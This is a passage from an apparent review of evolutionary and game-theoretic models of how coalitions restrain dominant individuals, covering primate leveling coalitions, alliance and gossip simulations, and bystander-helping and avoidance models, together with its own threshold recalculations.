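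The three groups with sharing had the lowest estimates of *b*, as Toyoda and colleagues expected. But the sample was only five groups, and one of the two without sharing had the second-largest number of males, which should have favoured sharing. Toyoda and colleagues tentatively attribute the lack of sharing there to the group's very high *b*, noting that its other males seemed too old or too immature to challenge the top male.

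### From baboons to foragers

Pandit and van Schaik claim that human leveling may need no weapons, political intelligence or moral communities. They base this on the version of the model without costs. Coalitions among human foragers are larger than those of baboons and do more to blur differences in rank, as this version predicts at low *b*. They infer that *b* is low because foragers generally live in pairs and few men have several wives. Language may reduce the costs of coordination, the risk of injury should favour larger coalitions, and a typical band has plenty of potential partners.

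Boehm's account reverses part of this reasoning. If foragers stay equal only by criticising, ridiculing, expelling or, in extreme cases, killing men who try to dominate, the even distribution of wives may be a result of leveling. In that case, it can't also be evidence that conditions favoured leveling in the first place. The baboon data have the same circularity, but it is harder to escape with foragers because nobody can observe how a band would share resources if it stopped restraining its strongest members.

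Male baboon coalitions take a female from a particular rival without changing his rank, whereas Boehm's foragers deny anyone the right to command the others and often act before a would-be leader has gained much power. Doing this seems to require a shared understanding of what counts as domineering, which is close to what Boehm meant by a moral community.

The appeal to language weakens the claim further. The model without costs fits foragers but greatly overestimates the size of baboon coalitions, so something must explain why people form large coalitions and baboons don't. If language is the answer, the explanation again relies on a special human faculty. Ihara cites Richard Wrangham's argument that only *Homo sapiens* could kill bullies by coalition, because conspiring to do so required language.

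The model can't represent weapons because it derives strength from payoff, and a spear lets a weak man kill a strong one without changing how many children either has had so far. The model shows that large leveling coalitions are possible in principle without weapons if initial payoffs are equal enough. It can't show that early humans met that condition, or that they could have formed such coalitions without spears if they didn't.

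## Alliances that grow out of repeated conflicts

Young criticized the primate model for leaving out social bonds. The simulation by Gavrilets and colleagues mostly models these bonds. Individuals who win a fight together become more likely to help each other in the next one, and opponents become less likely to. The simulation tracks whether lasting alliances form as a result, and whether one ever includes the whole group.

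In most of the earlier models, individuals join a coalition if it would leave them better off. In this simulation, they join without weighing costs against benefits or considering which side is likely to win. Gavrilets and colleagues argue that such calculations would have been very difficult for apes and early humans, who had many possible partners and whose alliances kept changing.

### How the simulation works

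A group has *N* members of different fighting ability. Each member has an affinity for each of the others, which is a number above zero for a friend and below zero for an enemy. All affinities start at zero. They need not be mutual, so a group of 20 has 380 of them. With the default settings, the simulation repeats these steps:

1. A member clashes with another member chosen at random. Each member starts one conflict per unit of time on average.
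2. Each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the conflict. Gavrilets and colleagues call this chance awareness.
3. Anyone who notices considers one of the two opponents, chosen at random, and may help it. If it doesn't, it considers the other opponent in the same way. The chance of helping depends only on its affinity for the opponent it is considering.
4. The two sides fight. A side's strength follows the square law: it is the average ability of the side's members multiplied by the square of their number. Its chance of winning is its share of the two sides' total strength.
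5. Everyone who fought updates its affinities. Members of the winning side gain 1 for each other, and members of the losing side gain 0.5. Affinities between opponents fall by 0.5 in both directions.
6. All affinities decay towards zero at a rate of 5 per cent per unit of time, so without new fights a friendship or a grudge loses half its strength in about 14 units.

The chance of helping someone for whom one has an affinity of *x* is

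1 / (1 + 19e^(−*x*/2))

This comes to 5 per cent for a stranger (*x* = 0), 39 per cent at an affinity of 5, and 89 per cent at 10. At −5 it is less than 0.5 per cent.

Suppose that A is three times as strong as each of B, C and D, and clashes with B. Alone, B wins 25 per cent of the time. If C joins B, their combined strength is 4 against A's 3, and they win 57 per cent of the time. If D joins as well, it is 9 against 3, and they win 75 per cent of the time. After a victory, B, C and D each like the other two more and A less, so A will probably face several of them again the next time it attacks one.

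The changes in affinity stand in for the costs and benefits of fighting, because they make a member more or less willing to step in again. Gavrilets and colleagues mention that one could represent the cost of helping more directly by subtracting a fixed amount from affinities within a coalition after each fight.

### Why alliances appear suddenly

Gavrilets and colleagues call two members allies if each is at least 50 per cent more likely to help the other than to help a stranger. An alliance is a connected network of allies. This definition is easy to meet, since one shared victory between strangers raises the chance of help from 5 to 8 per cent, enough to make them allies until the effect begins to fade. They therefore also measured how reliably allies helped each other, and how often two allies of the same member were also allies of each other.

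They changed one setting at a time and ran the simulation 20 times for each value. Small changes in several settings took the group abruptly from having no alliances to having at least one very strong one, whose members always supported each other. This happened when they made the group larger, made members more aware of conflicts or readier to help, or slowed down forgetting. Making losers grow fonder of each other had a similar but weaker effect. How much opponents came to dislike each other mattered relatively little.

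A rough calculation made for this report suggests why the change is so abrupt. With the default settings, an individual is one of the two original opponents in about two conflicts per unit of time, and any other member notices about one of these. A stranger helps in one out of 20 conflicts it notices, or about once every 20 units of time, and by then nearly two-thirds of the goodwill from the last shared victory has faded. A close ally helps almost every time, so only about 5 per cent of the goodwill fades between fights.

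Members therefore tend to remain strangers or allies, whichever they already are. If they notice more conflicts or forget more slowly, goodwill starts to build up faster than it fades. Each gain makes two members more likely to take the same side again, so goodwill then grows faster and faster. A larger group helps alliances form because any two members fight each other less often and have more chances to take the same side in other members' fights.

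Chance also made the size and strength of alliances vary greatly between runs with identical settings, although strong alliances usually lasted once formed.

These alliances make fighting ability less important but don't necessarily make the group more equal. Gavrilets and colleagues assume that the winners of a conflict share the benefit equally and the losers get nothing. Members of the same alliance then have very similar success, which depends only weakly on their fighting ability, but success can differ vastly between alliances. A weak individual in a strong alliance may do well at the expense of a strong individual with no allies.

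### One alliance for the whole group

To study longer periods, Gavrilets and colleagues added births and deaths and let the young inherit social ties. In one version, more successful members have more offspring. A newborn takes over its parent's affinities, and the others feel about it much as they felt about the parent. In the other version, a newcomer copies a role model's affinities, but the others start out indifferent to the newcomer.

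Without inheritance, the group usually has a few alliances at any time. Deaths shrink existing alliances, while newcomers start with no ties and may form new ones. Gavrilets and colleagues compare this pattern to the alliances that researchers have found in wild chimpanzees in Uganda and bottlenose dolphins off Australia and Scotland.

With strong inheritance, the largest alliance tends to absorb the rest. Its members win more conflicts and so have more offspring, who join the same alliance and help it win even more. Within several generations, everyone can belong to a single alliance and have about the same success, despite large differences in fighting ability. Gavrilets and colleagues call this the egalitarian state. They also suggest that females might reach it more easily than males, because bonds between mothers and daughters are often very strong.

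The egalitarian state doesn't always last. In one run with complete inheritance and the default rate of forgetting, a single alliance gradually grew to include the whole group by about time 5,200. It then quickly fell apart as its members fought among themselves. New alliances formed, one of them grew to exclude the others, and the cycle began again. The dominant alliance was fairly stable as long as at least one individual remained outside it.

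An outsider helps because fights against it put all the members on the same side. When two members of a group-wide alliance clash, the others like both and join either side at random. Any two helpers then face four equally likely outcomes. They can win together (a gain of 1), lose together (a gain of 0.5), or take opposite sides, with either one winning (a loss of 0.5 in both cases). On average they gain only 0.125. When a member clashes with a lone outsider, every helper joins the member and the alliance almost always wins, so each pair of helpers gains 1, eight times as much.

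In a group of 20 with a single outsider, only one conflict in ten involves the outsider. Even so, Gavrilets and colleagues calculate that the outsider's presence raises the average affinity within the alliance from 15 to 23.75. Their formula gives the same increase, 8.75, for a group of any size, so the relative gain is larger in small alliances. The average rises by 58 per cent in the group of 20 but by only about 13 per cent in a group of 100, where it would already be 65 without an outsider.

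### A condition for lasting equality

Gavrilets and colleagues conjecture that a group-wide alliance is stable if random ups and downs in affinity almost never turn two members into enemies. They take this to mean that the average affinity must be more than three standard deviations above zero. With some rounding, this gives

2α*N*ω²/μ > 10(var δ/δ̄² + 1 − ω²)

where α is the rate at which each member starts conflicts, ω is awareness and μ is the rate of forgetting. δ̄ and var δ are the mean and variance of the four changes in affinity: 1 for winning together, 0.5 for losing together, and −0.5 twice for fighting on opposite sides. The mean has to be positive, or members will on average like each other less after every fight.

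These figures were calculated for this reference from the default values and *N* = 20. The left side is 2 × 1 × 20 × 0.25/0.05 = 200. The mean change in affinity is 0.125 and the variance is 0.42, so the right side is 10 × (27 + 0.75), or about 278. The left side is smaller, so equality should be unstable. If the rate of forgetting falls to 0.025, the left side doubles to 400 and equality should last.

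This agrees with the simulations. The run with the default rate of forgetting went through cycles, while Gavrilets and colleagues' example of a lasting egalitarian state used a slower rate of 0.025. Slower forgetting helps the state last because it doubles the average affinity but increases the standard deviation by only about 40 per cent.

The same condition shows how far each of the other settings would have to change on its own:

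| Setting | Default | Needed for lasting equality |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 20 | At least 28 |
| Chance of noticing a conflict | 50% | More than 59% |
| Rate of forgetting | 0.05 | Less than 0.036 |
| Gain in affinity from losing together | 0.5 | More than 0.61 |

The exact values are unreliable because the condition is a conjecture and uses an approximation that works best for large groups. But the condition suggests that the default group is fairly close to the threshold, and a modest change in any of these settings could move it across.

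The last row shows a weakness. With the default values, the gain from winning together exactly cancels the two losses from fighting on opposite sides, so the positive mean comes entirely from the assumption that allies become fonder of each other when they lose. If a shared defeat left their feelings unchanged, the mean would be zero and equality could never be stable, however large the group or long its memory. Gavrilets and colleagues say that the effect of a shared defeat could be positive, negative or zero, and some allies surely blame each other for losing.

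### Gossip instead of memory

Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, also found a sudden transition to rule by the whole group, but through a different mechanism. The individuals in their model have no memory of who helped them, and join forces because they resent being dominated. Language lets them share this resentment without the dominant individual knowing.

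The model represents a foraging band of 30, in which the 15 males can compete for the top rank. Each male has a fixed number for his combined aggressiveness and bitterness, which in most simulations ranges from 0.01 to 1, with a median of 0.1. The model multiplies this number by an age factor, which rises from zero at birth to 1 at age 25 and falls back to zero at 50, when he dies. The result is his dominance score, and the male with the highest score gets the top rank.

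A coalition's score is the sum of its members' scores multiplied by a gossip factor:

gossip factor = γ_max / (1 + (*n*/150)²)

Here *n* is the number of members and γ_max represents how well the population can use language. The factor falls as the coalition grows, because keeping up with more people takes time. A common estimate is that a modern human can gossip with 150 people regularly enough to keep a group together. For a coalition of 15, the reduction for size is only 1 per cent, so the model uses the linear law with a discount. At a gossip factor of 0.15, a coalition has 15 per cent of its members' combined strength.

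An individual can join a coalition only if he raises its score and the new score is higher than his own. The simulation reshuffles members until no further move helps anyone, then advances by a year. Calmettes and Weiss ran it for 100 years at each value of γ_max. In their main example, one individual always ruled when γ_max was below about 0.15. Between 0.15 and 0.35, power switched between a single individual and a coalition of all 15, depending on whether an exceptionally dominant male was in his prime. Above about 0.35, the whole group ruled permanently, and no smaller coalition held the top rank at any value of γ_max.

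The critical values come from a simple formula. The coalition of all 15 takes over when

γ_max > 1.01 × (the highest individual score / the sum of all 15 scores)

The threshold is essentially the strongest individual's share of the group's total strength. In the main example, this share must have varied between about 15 and 35 per cent over the century, so the strongest male was between about 2.4 and 7.4 times as strong as the average of the others. The 15 and 35 per cent figures would be different in a group with a different spread of strength.

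The jump from one ruler to 15 also follows from the formula. Because the gossip factor hardly falls with size in such a small group, adding a member almost always makes a coalition stronger. At a factor of 0.15, a coalition of equals needs seven members to outrank any one of them. A pair can outrank its stronger member only if the factor is above 0.5.

Replacing 150 with a much smaller number splits the group into several coalitions of about that size. Calmettes and Weiss suggest a value of 2 or 3 for chimpanzees, whose top males sometimes share power. With the value back at 150 and a steeper penalty for size, about ten coalitions of roughly 150 members ruled jointly in a simulated population of 1,500.

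To represent free-riders, Calmettes and Weiss multiplied each potential coalition's score by a random number between 0 and 1. The transition still occurred, at 0.18 instead of 0.15. But the final coalition's random number was always above 0.95, so the group had in effect kept searching until it found a coalition with almost no free-riding. The result doesn't show that a group with many free-riders could function.

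They also simulated a group of chimpanzees with a dominant male acquiring weapons. When fights within the group became 200 times as deadly, the group died out within 90 years. They concluded that equality may have had to come before weapons, which would reverse the order in Boehm's account, where hunting weapons helped bring equality about. The result depends on the animals continuing to attack each other just as often after attacks became so deadly.

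### Joining a coalition that can't win

Calmettes and Weiss describe the transition as the point where resentful subordinates can topple any dominant individual. Their formula doesn't quite support this, because the coalition of 15 includes the dominant individual and his strength. The next table, calculated for this reference, separates the two cases. It assumes the other fourteen males each have a strength of 1 and gives the highest strength ratio, *s*, at which each outcome is possible.

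| γ_max | Strongest individual who would join the whole group | Strongest individual the other fourteen could beat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.35 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 13.7 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 1,400 | 13.9 |

When γ_max is 0.35, an individual with a strength of 6 would therefore join the other fourteen even though they couldn't defeat him. When γ_max is 1, even an individual a hundred times as strong as all the others combined would join them. He joins because the model gives every member the full rank of the coalition. In the contest games, members have to divide a prize instead, and someone so strong would lose a lot by sharing it equally.

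Calmettes and Weiss anticipate the related objection that nothing in their model makes the members of a coalition equal to one another. They reply that resentment drives coalitions to form, so any member who tried to dominate the others would provoke retaliation. That's a reasonable account of Boehm's foragers, but the simulation doesn't include it. The simulation always treats aggressiveness and bitterness as a single number, so the male with the strongest urge to dominate is also the one who most resents domination.

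The second column is the better guide to when the weak can restrain the strong. It is the linear law with the combined strength of the fourteen reduced by the gossip factor.

### What the thresholds measure

In the simulation by Gavrilets and colleagues, the thresholds concern information and memory much more than strength. Fighting ability doesn't appear in the stability condition, which assumes that both sides of a quarrel within the alliance are equally likely to win.

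This is a reasonable simplification for the groups they studied. They drew each member's ability at random between 0 and 10, so in a group of 20 the strongest is typically about twice as strong as the average of the others. Under the square law, two average members fighting together beat the strongest two times out of three. The weak could therefore win from the beginning, but they lacked a reason to help one another.

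A much stronger member would change this. Suppose that everyone in a group-wide alliance likes everyone else equally, and that two members, each backed by four helpers, clash. If one is twice as strong as each of the others, its side has a strength of 30 against 25 and wins 55 per cent of the time. If it is ten times as strong, its side has 70 against 25 and wins 74 per cent of the time. The alliance could satisfy the stability condition and still be quite unequal.

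Under the rules for updating affinity, an alliance could lose every fight against a powerful outsider and still become more united each time. Allies gain 0.5 in affinity when they lose together, which is four times the average gain from a quarrel within a group-wide alliance. Whether the alliance could ever win depends on the square law.

Gavrilets and colleagues assume the square law rather than deriving it from how apes or people fight. Data from human battles are often closer to the linear law, and the researchers suspect that the square law stopped applying to human societies as technology advanced. Under the linear law, an outsider ten times as strong as each member of an alliance would have an even chance against ten of them, instead of losing ten times out of eleven as under the square law. The sudden appearance of alliances may not depend on the square law, since the feedback between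 helping and affinity is its main cause, but the claim that alliances can overcome the strongest individual does depend on how strengths combine.

A more basic objection is that real animals may not follow these rules. Bissonnette and colleagues, who include Gavrilets, call it a serious limitation that nobody has shown the rules to be evolutionarily stable. For example, an individual who waited to join the larger side would presumably win more often than one who helped its friends. If such opportunists spread, the alliances might never form. Bissonnette and colleagues conclude that the model's psychology could be biologically irrelevant, and that researchers need to test which rules animals use.

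Gavrilets and colleagues proposed that larger brains took humans across the threshold by allowing bigger groups, more awareness of conflicts, better recruitment of allies and longer memories. This requires apes and humans to be on opposite sides of the critical values. Gavrilets and colleagues call this an important empirical question. They also warn against applying the model to people today, who do weigh costs, benefits and risks before taking sides.

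An experiment with people offers some evidence that information helps alliances form. In *Alliance Formation in a Side-Taking Experiment*, DeScioli and Kimbrough (2019) had groups of eight play a game in which pairs of players fought over a resource worth real money. Every player ranked the others by loyalty and automatically supported whichever of the two they had ranked higher. Players quickly formed alliances without being told to, and they formed more when they knew more about each other's loyalties. But the player with more supporters always won, so no player was individually stronger than another.

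## Why a bystander would help the victim

Gavrilets and colleagues assumed that individuals join in other members' fights, and critics objected that nobody had shown such behaviour could evolve. The difficulty is the free-rider problem, since everyone else in the group benefits when someone stops a bully, but only the one who steps in risks injury.

Suppose each witness to an attack gains 2 units if somebody stops it, and whoever stops it loses 1 unit in doing so. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. A single witness would step in. With two who behave alike, each steps in half the time in equilibrium, so the victim gets help 75 per cent of the time. With ten, each steps in only 7 per cent of the time, and the victim gets help 54 per cent of the time. Under Lanchester's square law, each helper would be safer if all ten came forward together, but somebody would still have to go first.

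*Group size effect and over punishment* describes an experiment where third parties could punish players for defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating the other. When there were more third parties, each punished slightly less, but the total punishment rose substantially. With enough third parties, the total was enough to deter defection. But a player who defects is no stronger than anyone else, so this is only indirect evidence about standing up to a bully.

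### An owner, a bully and a witness

In *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome*, Gavrilets (2012) modelled how a tendency to help victims could evolve. Each member of a group finds 50 units of a resource during its life, and each time another member challenges it for the unit.

If neither fights, the owner keeps the unit. If only one is willing to fight, that one gets it without a fight. If both fight, the stronger is more likely to win, and fighting harms both, the loser more than the winner. The paper compares the two strengths as a ratio, whereas Gavrilets uses the difference between them in lecture slides on the model.

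A third member sees the conflict and may join the owner. This helper never gets any of the resource, so its immediate payoff is zero at best. Each individual inherits three thresholds, one each for fighting as an owner, a bully and a helper. Each threshold determines how strong the individual must be, compared with its opponent, before it is likely to fight in that role. Individuals judge strength with some error.

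When fighting greatly reduces fitness and bystanders don't help, individuals evolve to fight only if they are relatively strong. Weaker owners give up their resources without resisting, so fights are rare, but the strongest group members have far more offspring than the others.

### Why stopping a bully pays

The helper's reward comes from competition over offspring. An individual's share of the group's offspring depends on *R*, the resources it has accumulated:

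share of offspring = *R*^β / (the sum of *R*^β over all members)

This is a contest success function in which resources take the place of fighting strength. If the exponent β is greater than 1, an individual with twice another's resources has more than twice as many offspring.

Suppose that β is 2, so that each individual's share of the offspring is proportional to the square of the units it holds. If three individuals have one unit each, each has a third of the offspring. If one then takes another's unit, they have 2, 0 and 1 units, and the squares are 4, 0 and 1. The bystander's share falls from 33 to 20 per cent, even though it still has its one unit.

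Gavrilets shows that this holds in general if reproductive success rises faster than in proportion to resources. An extra unit then raises a rich individual's weight in the competition by more than its loss lowers a poor one's weight, so everyone else's share shrinks. When β is 2, the other members' squares add up to

(*N* − 1) × (their mean² + their variance)

where *N* is the size of the group. For a given mean, anything that makes the others more equal reduces this sum. Each individual therefore does best if it has as much as possible itself while everyone else has the same amount. In a remark quoted by Science on Religion's *The evolution of egalitarianism* (2013), Gavrilets described the benefits of helping as "direct but delayed".

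The argument depends heavily on the exponent β. At β = 1 the theft leaves the bystander's share at a third, and at β = 0.5 the bystander benefits, because its share rises to 41 per cent. A value above 1 seems plausible for males who can use resources or rank to monopolise several mates. It is less plausible where each extra unit of food adds less to reproduction than the one before.

Even with a high exponent, a bystander has only a small stake in any one conflict. Suppose the bully already has 100 units, the victim has 25 and everyone else has 50, and the victim has just found one more. Gavrilets's formula implies that a bystander should pay at most the following to stop the bully from taking it:

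| Group size | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 units | 0.37 units | 0.43 units |
| 10 | 0.13 units | 0.25 units | 0.34 units |
| 15 | 0.09 units | 0.19 units | 0.28 units |

In a large group, the bully has less effect on any one bystander. The other uninvolved members gain exactly as much from the rescue as the helper does, and they lose nothing.

### When helping evolves

Gavrilets simulated 200 groups of ten under all 729 combinations of six settings with three values each. He also compared groups of 5 and 15. Each fight took 2, 4 or 8 units from the loser and 10, 20 or 40 per cent of that amount from the winner. The exponent β was 2, 3 or 4. Two other settings controlled how much chance affected fights and how badly individuals misjudged strength.

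The remaining setting was α, which determines how members' strengths combine. A coalition's strength is its members' average strength multiplied by *n*^α, where *n* is the number of members. This is the linear law when α = 1 and the square law when α = 2. An owner has at most one helper, so *n* is always 2 for a coalition. Gavrilets tried α = 1, 2 and 3, which give two individuals of strength 1 a combined strength of 2, 4 and 8 respectively.

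Helping evolved only when α was at least 3. It evolved more readily in small groups, when β was high, and when individuals judged strength accurately.

The harm from fighting probably explains why α has to be so high. A fight takes at least 0.2 units from the winner, more than the rescue is worth to a bystander in a group of ten at β = 2. It takes at least 2 units from the loser, several times more than any figure in the table. Helping can therefore benefit a bystander only if most bullies back down without a fight, and they have good reason to do so when two opponents together are eight times as strong as one.

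When helping did evolve, bullying became much rarer and inequality in reproduction fell sharply, though neither disappeared. Owners also kept their resources more often. Gavrilets sums up the evolved psychology as helping whenever it is feasible. The helper doesn't need to be related to the victim, expect a favour in return, or gain a reputation.

However, an α of 3 is very demanding. It makes two allies a match for an opponent of strength 8, whereas the earlier calculation of one against many gave a strength of 3. Two apes might come near 8 if one held the bully while the other bit it, but nobody has measured this.

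Gavrilets suggests that several helpers would strengthen the effect. Under the square law, an owner with two helpers has a strength of 9, which is more than an owner with one helper has at α = 3. But each helper could then leave the job to the other. The model avoids this problem because only one bystander witnesses each conflict, so nobody else will help if that bystander doesn't.

### Who is likely to step in

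A bystander's stake in stopping the bully is roughly proportional to its resources. In the group of ten with β = 2, a bystander with 80 units should give up at most 0.21 units to stop the bully, while one with 20 units should give up at most 0.05. The strongest bystander usually also faces the least danger, so the member most likely to help may be the one closest to the bully in strength.

In *Both Loved and Feared*, Gordon, Madden and Lea (2014) asked participants to judge characters in short written scenarios. Participants liked those who punished wrongdoing on someone else's behalf better than those who were dominant in other ways, even if the punishment failed. But they believed that only a dominant person could intervene successfully. Gordon and colleagues note that punishing for others can be evolutionarily stable if it improves the punisher's reputation, or if some individuals lose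 less by punishing than others do.

These explanations may work well for people, but they don't easily explain how equality began. Gavrilets notes that among animals, the bullies do the punishing. If only the strong can safely protect victims, they may become the new bullies.

### How unequal can the group be?

Gavrilets kept the standard deviation of strength at 1 in all these simulations. The results therefore show how well two allies must fight together for helping to evolve at that level of inequality, but not how much stronger a bully could become before helping disappeared.

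Under the combination rule, an owner and a helper who each have a strength of 1 are evenly matched with a bully whose strength ratio, *s*, is 8 when α is 3. Helping would probably stop being worthwhile at a ratio well below 8, because an even chance of losing at least 2 units is far too great a risk for such a small benefit.

How much a bystander should give up to stop the bully also depends on inequality in resources. In the group of ten with β = 2, suppose again that the victim has 25 units and the others have 50. If the bully also has 50, a bystander should give up at most 0.06 units. This limit rises to 0.15 when the bully has about 160 units, then falls to 0.05 when it has 1,000, because the bully then already has nearly all the offspring and one more unit makes little difference. As in the contest games, resistance is worth most when inequality is intermediate.

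In *Modelling the emergence of an egalitarian society in the n-player game framework*, Tamura and Takikawa change who resists whom. The owner may try to monopolise the resource, and a coalition of the other members can punish the owner. This is closer to Boehm's account of foragers.

They find that equality evolves more easily in large groups, whereas Gavrilets finds that helping evolves more easily in small ones. The results probably differ because a larger group in their model can form a larger coalition against the owner. Gavrilets's model never has more than one helper, so extra members only dilute the benefit.

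Low costs of competition also favour equality in Tamura and Takikawa's model. Payoffs that would let a despot take a lot favour it too, presumably because the others then have more to gain by resisting. Unlike Gavrilets, they find that variation in strength matters, and that it promotes equality. But this doesn't mean that equality would survive the arrival of one overwhelmingly strong individual, because a group whose members vary in strength may still have nobody who could match several others.

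### Leaving instead of fighting

A victim that can go elsewhere may not need a helper. Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding the bullies*, simulated groups in which individuals choose whom to deal with. In each round, every individual visits one other, and the two compete for a resource by playing either hawk (fight for it) or dove (give way). With the payoffs they used for their main results, an individual gets:

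| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Plays hawk | *f* if it ranks higher, 0 if it ranks lower | 1 |
| Plays dove | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The higher-ranking individual wins every fight, and *f* is the value of the victory minus what the winner loses by fighting. Foley and colleagues varied *f* from 0 to 1.

Individuals can avoid fights by following a convention about who plays hawk and who plays dove. The host plays hawk under an ownership convention, and the visitor does under a host-guest convention. Foley and colleagues count either convention as cooperation, because everyone gets a turn at winning and nobody fights.

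The top-ranking individual has no reason to follow a convention once *f* exceeds 0.4. It then gets more by fighting a hawk than by yielding to one, and playing hawk against a dove is always better. An individual lower in the ranking wins only some of its fights, so against hawks met at random it prefers to fight if

(its chance of outranking its opponent) × *f* > 0.4

In a group of 20, four individuals should always play hawk when *f* is 0.5, and ten should when *f* is 0.76. When half the group always plays hawk, the lowest-ranking individual can no longer gain by playing hawk against whoever it meets. In simulations with random meetings, the convention collapsed at about *f* = 0.7, and the group split into a top half that always fought and a bottom half that always gave way.

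When individuals could choose whom to visit, the convention survived at every value of *f*. They learned by reinforcement to return to hosts who had given them good payoffs, and so they stopped visiting bullies. At most about 20 per cent of the group always played hawk, and this fell to about 15 per cent at *f* = 0.9. Nobody had to form a coalition or even communicate. The convention survived even when individuals learned whom to visit 100,000 times more slowly.

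Isolation hurts a bully by reducing its income. Under the host-guest convention, an individual gets 1 for its own visit and 0.4 for each visitor it receives. Individuals receive one visitor on average, so the average income is 1.4 per round. A bully that has driven away all its visitors gets only 1. The lowest-ranking individuals do best because they attract the most visitors.

Foley and colleagues then let rank depend on accumulated payoffs. Bullies now lost rank as well as payoffs, learned to give way to visitors again, and became popular hosts. This raised their rank until they could bully again. Every individual went through these cycles and spent about the same amount of time at each rank, so inequality disappeared in the long run. About 11 per cent of encounters still ended in fights, compared with 31 per cent when individuals met at random and their ranks were fixed.

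This model sets no upper limit on strength, but making the higher-ranking individual stronger would change nothing, because it already wins every fight and takes the full *f*, however small the difference in rank. Foley and colleagues varied the value of winning but not the degree of superiority.

The model also limits a bully to visiting one individual per round. With two visits, a bully would earn 2 per round while the others averaged about 1.44, so isolation would no longer put it at a disadvantage. Its victims still earn something when they yield. When Foley and colleagues reduced the payoffs used for ranking so that yielding earned nothing, the convention survived but the regular rise and fall of bullies stopped.

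Even in the model, individuals can't avoid a bully completely, because they can stop visiting it but can't refuse its visits. Foley and colleagues acknowledge that they assume bullies can't create general obstacles, and that bullies become more of a problem when individuals aren't free to change partners. Avoidance could therefore fail against a bully strong enough to stop others from leaving or to control something they all need, however many other partners they had.

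## What moves the threshold

The models give different thresholds partly because they test different conditions and measure inequality in different ways.

| Model | Combination rule | Condition tested | Measure of inequality | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fighter against many | Between the linear and square laws | Feasible | Strength ratio, *s* | For ten challengers, 10 if they attack singly and 55 if all attack at once | Chimpanzees' caution fits the square law, but battle casualties are often closer to the linear law |
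| Contest with a cost of joining | Square law, with chance | Profitable | *s* | For ten challengers at a cost of 0.05, joining pays between 20 and 50 | Calculation only |
| Games of power between players or states | Sum | Feasible and stable | Share of all power | One half, or less if the challengers distrust one another | Historical systems often ended in hegemony |
| Leveling coalitions of male primates | Sum of payoffs | Feasible and profitable | Contest potential, *b* | 0.5 in a large group | Baboons fit in part, macaques poorly |
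| Alliances from repeated conflicts | Square law, with chance | Stable | None in the stability condition | At least 28 members with the default settings | Nobody has shown that animals follow the rules |
| Coalitions built by gossip | Sum times a gossip factor | Feasible | Strongest individual's share of all strength | About equal to the gossip factor | Simulation only |
| Bystanders who help a victim | Average strength times *n*^α | Profitable | Spread of strength, which stays fixed | α of at least 3 | Simulation only |

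If strengths add and the stronger side always wins, the coalition fails when the strong party has half of the total strength or more. This is the threshold in Caplow's triads and in the balance-of-power games. The primate model has the same threshold, but it is less obvious because the model is expressed in terms of *b*. Leveling becomes impossible at the value of *b* that gives the top male half of all fertilisations. These models agree because they all assume that strengths add, so their agreement is not independent evidence for a limit of one half.

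### Changing the combination rule

In the square law as Gavrilets and colleagues use it, a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths multiplied by their number. The following recalculation, which is this report's own, applies that rule to the payoffs that Pandit and van Schaik simply add.

At *b* = 0.6 in a group of five, the lower four males together have 0.65 times the top male's payoff, so they lose if payoffs simply add. If we multiply their sum by four, they have 2.6 times his payoff and win. The second and third males could win as a pair if we double their sum, which gives them 1.12 times his payoff.

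In a large group, the males below the top one together have (1 − *b*)/*b* times his payoff, and the first few of them have nearly all of it. Under the square law, the number of challengers that can beat him is therefore somewhat more than *b*/(1 − *b*):

| Contest potential, *b* | Challengers needed if payoffs add | Challengers needed under the square law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2 |
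| 0.5 | No number is enough | 2 |
| 0.6 | No number is enough | 2 |
| 0.7 | No number is enough | 3 |
| 0.8 | No number is enough | 5 |
| 0.9 | No number is enough | 10 |

The one-half limit disappears, but this version of the square law greatly overstates what weak members contribute. At *b* = 0.9, the tenth challenger has one ten-billionth of the top male's payoff, yet adding him turns the coalition's loss into a win.

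The earlier calculation of one fighter against many can be extended to unequal challengers. Suppose that each male is as good at attacking as at withstanding blows, and that all the challengers can reach the top male. The coalition's strength is then

½ × (the sum of the members' strengths + the square of the sum of their square roots)

For equal challengers this gives *n*(*n* + 1)/2, as before. At *b* = 0.6, the lower four males have a strength of 1.37 and still win. But the threshold rises only from 0.48 to 0.66 in a group of five, and from 0.5 to 0.69 in a very large group. So a limit remains if weak members add only as much as they can contribute to a fight.

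All of these figures use payoff in place of fighting strength. One case suggests that this substitution matters more than the combination rule. Van Schaik and colleagues list a wild group of white-faced capuchin monkeys in which the second and third males overthrew the first, although *b* was between 0.64 and 0.83. Two such allies can win only if *b* is below 0.38 when payoffs add, 0.53 by the formula for unequal fighters, or 0.63 under the square law. None of the three rules explains their success, so the males were probably closer in strength than in payoff.

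### The cost of joining

Among great apes, an established alpha male can usually intimidate the whole community, according to *Egalitarian revolution in the Pleistocene?* (2008), a press summary of the alliance simulation. He is unlikely to be stronger than all the others combined, so their reluctance to take risks or failure to coordinate probably protects him.

The threshold depends heavily on how the difficulty and danger of acting together change with the size of the coalition. Pandit and van Schaik expect coordination to become harder and injury less likely as a coalition grows. In their formula, a member's risk of injury is proportional to his rank within the coalition divided by the number of members. A male therefore becomes safer when weaker males join, but the weakest member faces the same risk in a coalition of any size.

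The earlier contest calculation assumed a fixed loss for each member who joined. Suppose instead that the strong individual inflicts a total injury worth 0.2 of the prize, spread equally over its attackers. Joining is then worthwhile for four challengers until *s* reaches 38, for ten until it reaches 337, and for twenty until it reaches about 1,475. These limits are so high partly because the ratio form gives even a badly outmatched coalition some chance of winning. The important change is that joining a larger coalition is now worthwhile against a stronger opponent, whereas with a fixed loss of 0.05 joining was never worthwhile for a coalition of eleven.

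For coalitions that change ranks, the benefit also depends on the coalition's size. The formulas of van Schaik and colleagues imply that, in a group of ten, two or three allies can each lose up to 4 or 5 per cent of all fertilisations without ending up worse off. Five allies can each lose only about 2 per cent, because the lowest-ranking of them gains little by moving up one place.

### Awareness

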